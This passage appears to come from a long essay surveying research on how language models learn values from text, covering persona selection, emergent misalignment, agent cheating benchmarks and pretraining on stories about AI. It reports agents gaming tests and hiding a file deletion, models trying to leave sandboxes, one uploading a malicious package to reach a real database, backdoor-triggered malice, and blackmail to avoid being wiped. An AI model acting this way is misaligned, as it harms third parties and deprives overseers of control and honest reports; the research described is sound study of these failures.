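Davis's admired individuals are the hardest group to test a model against. Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School, who ran a separate comparison of GPT-4 with Appiah, told Scientific American that the model had learned "to pretend to be Dr. Appiah" from his earlier columns. He added that people could also ask for advice in the style of Mother Teresa or Barack Obama. Raters can say whether they like such advice, but only the person being imitated can say whether they would have given it, which is impossible for someone who has died, such as Mother Teresa.

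The survey results give a reason to doubt these imitations. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found in two large surveys that models reproduce a group's range of answers much better than they predict the answers of any individual in it. Given a description of a person, a model tends to answer as similar people typically would. Florence Nightingale became famous largely by refusing to do what was typical of wealthy Victorian women, so an imitation that answered like a typical woman of her class would lose the judgement that made her worth consulting.

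## Which values language models act on

A base model that can imitate Florence Nightingale, even roughly, can also imitate a poisoner. People have written ransom notes as well as sermons, and a model would predict text less accurately if it gave a villain's next line a low probability because the line was wicked. It therefore learns about honesty as a trait that only some speakers have.

The output of a good predictor can be described as a weighted sum over the characters who might be speaking or acting:

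P(next words | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(next words | character, text)

This sum shows why a base model has no single set of values, although nobody programs the sum into the network. Take a story in which a customer hands a pharmacist ten pounds too much. Suppose the text so far makes it 70% likely that the pharmacist is honest, and that an honest pharmacist returns the money 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10% of the time. The model should then give a 66% probability that he returns the money. If an earlier sentence mentions that he has been stealing from the till for years, and the chance that he is honest drops to 10%, the figure falls to 18%, even though the network and what it has learned about honesty are unchanged.

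*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completed a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows, but this isn't evidence that the model would sabotage a colleague.

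### How one character becomes the usual one

A base model can serve as a crude assistant without further training. If its prompt opens with a dialogue in which a character called the Assistant answers questions well, the most likely continuation is another good answer. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 version of such a prompt that began with 14 sample conversations. Post-training adjusts the network so that the helpful character appears without the samples.

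According to the persona selection model, a network learns to produce many characters during pretraining, and post-training mostly selects one of them and refines it. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to earlier writers. They think it reasonable to discuss the Assistant's goals as one would those of David, another character the network produces, without attributing goals to the network itself.

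The proposal also predicts what a model will learn from a training example, which pairs a prompt with a reply. The thing to ask is what sort of character would reply like that:

P(character | prompt, reply) ∝ P(reply | prompt, character) × P(character)

Dewey's value learner uses the same rule to infer what people value rather than who is speaking. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. They could train it to reply that it doesn't know what they are, or that it can't disclose them. Both replies protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues expect training on it to produce a character that is more willing to lie about other things.

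Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activations that has the Assistant character at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the base models, so post-training did not create it. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant end, and it then behaved less like an assistant.

Other evidence comes from slips in which models write as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why people crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Models also repeat ideas from fiction about machines. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as "making paperclips", the standard aim of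 the runaway AI in stories and thought experiments. Developers would have had little reason to reward that answer.

Quixote's agent only followed the events of one type of story, so it had no characters to choose between. This made it narrow but easy to inspect. If the agent stole, its developers could find the reason by adding up the rewards. A language model can behave sensibly in situations that no developer described, but its developers have to infer from its behavior which character they have ended up with.

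### Training on one bad habit

*Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025, showed that training a language model on insecure code can also change the values it expresses on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples discussed morality or people. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious, and some recommended that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to the same questions.

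Insecure code does not do the damage by itself. The researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for it for a computer security class, and that copy did not become malicious. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what each example implies about the writer. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who supplies a flaw on request is being helpful. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

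Developers have turned the second case into a technique called inoculation prompting. If they can't remove a bad habit from the training examples, they rewrite the prompts to ask for it, so that the habit is no longer evidence that the character the model plays has bad values.

Wang and colleagues later found an internal signal that was more active in versions of GPT-4o that had gone wrong in this way than in the original model. The bad behavior increased when they strengthened the signal and decreased when they weakened it. The signal also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. So training on bad code seems to have made the models act like a type of person described in the text they had already learned from.

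The effect extends beyond morality. Marks and colleagues describe another experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. A person who uses those names probably lived at that time.

This suggests that models learn related values together from text. In what people write, carelessness with a stranger's safety tends to appear alongside other faults, so a model that learns one may learn the others. This could also help developers, because training on a few thousand considerate replies might make a model considerate in ways the examples don't show.

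The Bayesian description is only approximate. Suppose each piece of insecure code were 1% more likely to come from a malicious programmer than from a careless one. If the pieces were independent evidence, 6,000 of them would multiply the odds of malice by about 10²⁶. A literal Bayesian would be certain of malice, yet about four out of five of the model's answers were still acceptable. Perhaps the model learned to play a character who usually hides his malice, or perhaps training shifts habits without settling on any one character. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the literal Bayesian description somewhat too strong.

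Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model then gave malicious answers to the open questions mainly when the trigger was present. Anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have seen mostly polite answers and might have assumed that it always behaved that way.

### Preferences and expressed values

If post-training produces a fairly stable character, its choices should be consistent. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, presented them to language models two at a time, and asked which the model preferred. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices, using a formula that psychologists have long applied to people:

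P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ measures how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. If the average is 1 for x and 0 for y, and each variance σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x over y about 84% of the time. A model that chose at random, or preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, would fit the formula badly.

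The formula fitted larger and more capable models better, and their preferences were less often circular. Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued a life in the United States below one in China, and a life in China below one in Pakistan. OpenAI probably didn't reward this ranking, and few authors are likely to have written it down. The model may have combined common attitudes in text into an uncommon one, or learned the ranking from the people who rated its replies. The method may also account for part of it, because a model that must choose between two outcomes can't answer that they are equal, and a slight habit of wording can then look like a preference.

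The consistency of language models' choices is a mixed result for anyone who hoped that machines would inherit human values. A coherent set of utilities is easier to study than a collection of unrelated habits, but human values aren't especially coherent, as Sotala's addict and Riedl's rule-breaking heroes illustrate. If a model's choices fit one scale of value, training has probably simplified the values in the text.

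Marks and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own base model. They wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had the model continue the message from just before the result of the toss. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held over 50 variants with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The base model wrote the result that led to the harmless task close to 50% of the time.

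The test therefore shows that post-training made the assistant's preferences affect the model's predictions even where the user was speaking. The base model may still have learned preferences from reading, since 50% is the correct prediction for a fair coin whatever the model knows about poisoning.

*Values in the Wild* (2025) examined the values that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, expressed in ordinary use. The researchers took about 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply involved some judgement beyond plain fact. A language model then identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common, each in nearly a quarter of the conversations.

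Those sound like values from a job description, and they probably come largely from post-training. The rarer ones depended on the subject. Claude stressed healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. It is implausible that developers taught each pairing separately, so Claude seems to have learned from its pretraining text what a decent professional would care about in each situation.

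The study also recorded how Claude responded to users' expressed values. Claude strongly supported them in 28.2% of conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3%. It mostly resisted when users wanted something harmful. Its agreement is harder to interpret, because a considerate adviser and a flatterer would both agree with most people. These figures also describe what Claude said, and a model that praises thoroughness in conversation may still skip much of the work on a task.

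### What agents do when they could cheat

Companies now give language models tasks that take many steps, with access to files, programs and sometimes the internet. A model used this way is called an agent, and it may or may not act on its values. The usual test is whether it cheats when the cheating would go unnoticed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

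OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The figures for individual models are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of that size is too small to explain the difference between the lowest and highest rates.

A low score on everyday tasks doesn't guarantee a low score in other settings. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tests with explicit rules, and all five broke them, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat, and it regards its figures as lower bounds because its detection software may have missed some cheating. When testers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half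 the time. The Decoder describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about a prohibited action and then carried it out.

The most detailed published account of such conduct comes from Anthropic and concerns its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents during exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

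In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. The researchers reran the episode from various points with edited evidence. When the evidence showed more clearly that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive.

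Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning. It found no evidence that the model had tried to hide anything or had a goal beyond the exercise. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

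Anthropic then simulated these situations. In one simulation, the model could solve the exercise only by breaking the rules. In the other, it couldn't finish an ordinary computing job without leaving its sandbox, the closed-off part of the computer where it was supposed to stay.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
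| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but committed a severely harmful act in a third of the other runs, so neither number measures a general quality such as honesty. The rates are probably also higher than in normal use, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad conduct. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated at least part of the simulated situation as fake.

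### Excuses, instructions and company

Models often write excuses in these cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. Anthropic sorted the milder excuses that Mythos 5 produced during training, and in the largest group, 42.1%, the model argued in effect that the tests wouldn't check. People make this excuse too, so a model could have learned it from them, or it could have arrived at it because the tests in training often didn't check.

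Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated 33% of the time. With a list of forbidden acts and a threat of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings than with no warning. Some of the cheating also shifted from looking up published solutions to probing the testing equipment. Many of these models could follow a rule against cheating, but did not treat honest work as part of the task until someone stated the rule.

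*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. The share that cheated reached 94% when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded, and most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Even on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

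One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that a record full of accepted cheating is the beginning of a story about a team that cheats, so the most likely next character is another cheater. But the agents may also have treated the record as information about what the job allowed, as a new employee might.

### How much comes from the reading

The spread from 0.8% to 62.8% suggests, but doesn't prove, that later training matters more than reading. All the big developers pretrain on enormous amounts of human text, much of which must overlap, yet their agents behave very differently. However, the developers don't publish their training texts, so nobody outside can check how similar they are. The models also differ in ability, which can affect their scores even if their dispositions are the same. If two agents cheat only when they are stuck, and one gets stuck on 2% of the tasks and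 the other on 60%, their scores will be 2% and 60%. Greater ability can also increase cheating, because a stronger agent may notice a shortcut that a weaker one would miss.

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. But a new version may differ in its pretraining corpus as well as its post-training.

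The best evidence comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained from the same partly finished model, so their pretraining was identical. One version received more training on tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible jobs where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Its biased reasoning had an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic released and 5.2 for the model both started from. The released version was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the extra tasks may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable and its safety scores looked only slightly worse, but the company now considers leaving out the extra tasks a mistake.

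For a second comparison, Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in settings that rewarded cheating. In a simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models tested ever did.

Later training can therefore change a model's conduct a great deal even when the text it first learned from stays the same. These experiments can't measure what that text contributed, because both versions of the model learned from it. All of the results are consistent with the view that decent conduct comes largely from human text. On this view, developers reward a limited range of good replies, and the model extends them to millions of situations because it has already learned what sort of person replies like that. The emergent misalignment experiments show this happening with a bad example, and the varied values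 in Claude's conversations suggest that it happens with good ones. Anthropic's record gives the view some further support, since biased reasoning declined across its models before the company was tracking it closely, apparently as a side effect of training aimed at other things.

A less comforting reading is that post-training adds only a shallow tendency to behave well to a network that could produce almost any character, and that this tendency fails when a task is impossible or a colleague gets away with cheating. Reinforcement learning might also create aims that no character in the text ever had. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so training can produce purposeful behaviour without human examples. Marks and colleagues describe a milder version, in which an assistant trained to keep users talking learns to switch to whichever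 character each user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then be aiming to hold the user's attention, even though none of the characters would be. They expect longer post-training to give such aims more opportunity to develop, though they had not noticed their model of assistants becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

Failure under pressure doesn't by itself favour the second interpretation. People also cut corners when the honest route is blocked and everyone else is doing it, and a model that had learned its conduct faithfully from human text would have learned to do the same. A stronger reason not to rely on the text is that Mythos 5 changed so much after a modest change in its later training. A character acquired from reading may supply most of an assistant's everyday decency, but the evidence so far suggests that in long tasks with a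 score at the end, whatever the developers rewarded has more influence. To find out how much the reading adds, researchers would have to keep the later training fixed and change what the model reads.

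## Which texts a machine should read

The people who discussed Quixote in 2016 disagreed about what such a machine should read. Riedl wanted it to read everything a culture had produced, from the Bible and fables to science fiction. He told Vice that anyone who curates the stories claims to know better than all of society what is right, and he doubted that a machine could get a true sense of society without reading about its antiheroes. He also thought a bigger collection would be safer, because more examples make it easier to find "that average behavior". On Science Friday he said that people who cherry-pick stories may unintentionally reinforce some kinds of behaviour.

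Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the Center for American Progress, told Vice that the choice of stories is a political question. He saw no way to avoid filtering, since the makers of such a system exercise judgement at every point. Riedl preferred stories to other data, such as a society's complete financial records, and wanted each robot to learn from the stories of the society where it would work. His plans would also require such judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a story and who belongs to the society.

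A commenter under *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* cared more about the order of reading. Parents give small children fairy tales in which good and evil are distinct, and keep disturbing films for later. The commenter wanted machines to start the same way, and to read stories that break moral rules only after someone had tested their moral base and found it solid. Readiness is easier to judge in children, who may cry at a story they aren't ready for.

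### Robin Hood, a treasurer and a detective

Robin Hood, one of Vice's examples of a good criminal, shows a tension between Riedl's two arguments. If a machine learns average behaviour, thousands of heroes who pay for things outweigh his robberies, and including him makes no difference. If including him does make a difference, the machine has learned something other than the average. Moreno's point holds either way, because someone must judge whether to include Robin Hood and whether to use the bloody early ballads or a children's film. Under the commenter's plan, the machine would read about him after learning that theft is wrong. It could then look for what sets this thief apart, or conclude that its first lessons were false.

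An unreliable narrator is harder. Suppose a novel is narrated by the treasurer of a church roof fund, who insists throughout that he has only borrowed the money. Nearly every sentence favours him, so counting gives the wrong answer. A filter for harmful content would pass the book, because he is courteous and nobody gets hurt. The evidence against him is that the roof still leaks in the last chapter. The commenter's plan does best here, because the machine can compare his account with the many honest ones it has already read.

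A filter for harmful text might also remove a crime novel because it depicts murder. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier meant to avoid this kind of mistake on web pages. It sorts them into safe, toxic and "topical", which covers text that deals with a harmful subject without being harmful. For toxic pages, its precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.81. If a corpus resembled the test set and contained 1,000 toxic pages, the filter would catch about 810, miss 190, and wrongly remove about 110 other pages. Some of those 110 might be topical pages that explain why the toxic ones are harmful.

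### What became of average behaviour

Riedl himself had written that stories interesting enough to tell are outliers, so averaging them would capture little. Language models also turned out to learn what usually happens next in a particular kind of scene, rather than an average across all scenes, because distinguishing between situations helps them predict text.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) measured the difference. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 5,900 of them, both are polite and the advice is good. In the other 100, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. An automated tester then held ordinary conversations with the model about subjects not in the stories, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping.

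Helpers did harm in 1.7% of the stories, and in all 100 of those they did it after an insult. The model trained on the stories never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it. A copy trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9%. The model had learned how helpers respond to an insult rather than their average behaviour, which would have led it to give harmful advice to all users at a rate of about 1.7%.

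A mostly decent library therefore protects less than Riedl hoped, because a few stories can determine what a machine does in a situation the others don't cover. He was right that quantity helps to some extent, since in related tests on a base model, mixing the stories with text like that used in pretraining greatly weakened their effect.

The type of character who sets the example also matters. In another experiment, the stories contained helpful characters who talked about bees whenever they were told not to do something, and dismissive characters who talked about crows. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the same model to be dismissive, it talked about crows more often than bees, so it had learned both habits and associated each with a type of person.

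The resemblance can be unintended. The researchers wrote stories whose helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. The assistant adopted the habits of people from places like Yale and Cambridge 49.6% of the time, and those of people from less prestigious universities 21.7% of the time. Its opinions also shifted. When characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first and the others argued for helping people alive today, the assistant's answers to open questions favoured future generations 54.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the universities were assigned at random.

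If this carries over to real books, a likeable hero with one bad habit may be a greater risk than a brutal villain. Robin Hood, for example, is generous, skilled and polite to the poor, but he robs the rich. The treasurer is educated, patient and eager to explain himself, and assistants usually write that way too.

### Stories about machines

The 2016 discussions touched on stories about machines, but nobody seriously asked what a machine would learn from them, or whether it might take them as descriptions of itself. Vice mentioned HAL 9000 and Skynet, and Riedl included science fiction in the machine's reading. On Science Friday, Flatow brought up Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, but only as an example of a machine trained on web searches. Under the forum post, one reader joked about an AI reading *Superintelligence* and getting an idea from it. The question hardly mattered for Quixote, whose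 stories were about errands and had no robots in them. But it matters for language models, because developers train them to answer as AIs, and a good deal of what people have written about AIs describes them turning on humans.

Alex Turner named this worry "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. A model trained on text in which AIs deceive people and seize power may predict that an AI assistant, the character it has to play, will do the same.

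In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by changing what models read about AI and then giving them identical post-training. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that read 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a last stage of pretraining on better and longer documents. For one model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the web text. Two others read the ordinary text plus documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a temptation and either gives in or resists. Other language models had written these documents as news articles, research papers, film plots and so on.

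The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, the model has to design its successor, and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and recorded how often it chose the misaligned action. These are the results before post-training:

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
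|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Results also improved on the textbook questions in the last column, which had no documents written for them, though their themes were similar.

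The evidence that stories about misbehaving AIs make models behave worse is weaker. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, but guessing would give 50%, so this small model may partly have been guessing. Adding about five billion tokens on misbehaving AIs raised the rate by only six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those extra documents chose the bad action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the one trained on good examples. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

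The strongest contrary evidence comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained two copies on 230,000 of the same documents, one on the good ones and the other on the bad ones. They used neither for a third copy. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training.

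On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original experiment. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read good documents and the copy that had read bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy that had read neither. When the models worked as agents and could cheat on impossible programming tasks or break rules in secret, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make a model more aware of the ways an AI can go wrong.

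It is also unclear whether a model identifies more with machines than with humans. In preliminary tests for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs did not affect the assistant significantly more than stories about humans. Removing all stories about robots from the training text would still leave stories about people who resemble the assistant.

### Stories written to order

Anthropic tried using stories to fix a more specific problem. In one of its tests, an AI reading a company's email discovers that an employee who is having an affair is about to wipe the AI. Claude models from 2025 often tried to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that the model treated the scene as the opening of a thriller and continued it in the way it had learned from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in another such test when the AI in the scene had a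 name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

The researchers therefore had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. They trained base models on these stories, alone or mixed with documents about the constitution, and then on some ordinary conversations. This looks like a return to Quixote, but it differs at every step:

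| | Quixote | Anthropic's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the stories | Paid contributors, or a plot graph that the researchers drew | A language model working from the company's constitution |
| What a story supplies | The order of events in an errand | An AI's conduct, with its reasons and state of mind |
| How it changes the machine | Events become rewards for trial-and-error learning | The model learns to predict the story's words |
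| What the researchers measured | Whether the agent followed a plot in a simulation of the same errand | Whether the model did wrong in situations the stories don't cover |

The second row matters most. Anthropic's stories describe their characters' thoughts at length, whereas Quixote discarded them. The narrators describe an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

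The stories also helped with problems they didn't mention. A large collection of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

Riedl's objection to curators fully applies here, because a company decides what good conduct is and has a machine write stories that illustrate it. The model doesn't learn a culture's tacit beliefs from these stories.

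Other results count against relying on fiction. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of stories, one of them made of classic novels, such as Huckleberry Finn, rewritten to include a kindly AI. Models trained on either collection did far worse on the researchers' questions than models trained on short documents about AIs facing specific temptations. The documents were closer to the test, and most of the words in a novel describe plot and scenery. The models may also have been too small to apply a lesson from Huckleberry Finn to a question about designing their own successors. Anthropic's stories focused on the AI's decisions and were used to train larger models, which may explain why they worked better.

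Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of their stories matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. They also found that models answered somewhat differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe, so a model can learn a character without fully taking it on. They don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

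### Early or late

The commenter's plan to teach simple morality first and complications later has some support. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good conduct. Models that had read about different specifications could draw different values from the same examples. Earlier reading can therefore determine what a later story teaches, as the commenter expected with Robin Hood. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also cites evidence that safety measures make a model more robust if they start earlier in pretraining.

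Tice and colleagues varied the timing directly. Some of their models read the extra documents throughout, some only during midtraining, and some only in a short final stage that made up the last 1% or less of pretraining. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training:

| When the model read the documents | Good AIs: before | Good AIs: after | Bad AIs: before | Bad AIs: after |
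|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Final stage | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

A model that read no extra documents scored 45% before post-training and 35% after.

The commenter wanted immoral stories to come late, but here they did the most damage when they came late. Models that read about bad AIs throughout training saw roughly ten times as many such documents as models that read them only at the end, yet behaved better. The late documents may have had more influence because they were more recent, or post-training may correct bad conduct more easily in models that have been exposed to it for longer.

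This doesn't quite test the commenter's plan, because no model in the table was trained on good documents first and bad ones afterwards. The documents also state plainly what each AI did and why, so they are closer to fables than to novels with a dishonest narrator. The commenter's plan also required somebody to check the moral base before moving on, which is easier with a language model than it was with Quixote, because researchers can stop the training and question the model.

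### Leaving the bad examples out

Even if adding good examples helps more than removing bad ones, developers might want to do both. But a model trained on no text about cruelty may fail to recognise it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) examined this risk in models trained on clean web pages mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse. Models trained on a larger share of 4chan text wrote more abuse, but abusive text was also easier to detect from their internal numbers. The researchers then steered the models by adjusting those numbers as the models wrote. After steering, the models trained on more abuse wrote less of it than the others, probably because a tendency is easier to suppress when it is clearly separated from other tendencies in those numbers.

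*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked dangerous knowledge about them, and that further training didn't easily restore it. Filtering out abusive and otherwise harmful text worked less well, and models trained without it were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models trained on it. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can compose an insult or a lie from ordinary words but can't reconstruct a technical procedure that was missing from its training text.

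There are ways to keep the understanding without the imitation. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, leave harmful passages in the text but don't reward the model for predicting them. In its simplest form, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log P(wₜ | all earlier words)

Here wₜ is the word at position t, and mₜ is 0 for words in a harmful passage and 1 for all others. Ordinary pretraining sets every m to 1. Suppose a shopkeeper in a crime novel opens a letter that threatens to burn down her shop, then telephones the police. The model isn't trained to predict the threat, so it doesn't practise writing threats. It is still trained to predict the telephone call, which is hard without understanding the letter. In experiments, the method made models better at recognising abusive text without making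 them produce more of it.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) instead rewrites harmful pages so that they explain the harm. That suits a web page that recommends a swindle, but it would ruin the treasurer's confession, because a reader who is told that the treasurer is lying gets no practice in noticing it.

Familiarity with misconduct helps a model recognise it, but may also make it easier for later training to spread it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models and an artificial corpus in which the researchers controlled the share of data showing a misaligned way of doing the tasks. They then trained each model to misbehave on one narrow task and measured how far the misbehaviour spread to other tasks, relative to its effect on the trained task. For a task that was hard to learn, that ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of misaligned data in pretraining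 grew. Artificial tasks are very different from novels, though, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on a large language model.

Developers also can't count on a filter to catch all harmful text. The helpers who give harmful advice in the *Story Imprinting* stories stay friendly and sound plausible, so a filter that looks for abuse or threats could easily let these stories through.

Many developers have sided with Moreno and filter what their models read. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to find which filters developers use against harmful content, then tested the effects of those filters. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in the remaining text. This may happen because a woman's account of the racist abuse she received contains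 many of the same words as the abuse, so a filter can remove her account along with her explanation of why the abuse was wrong.
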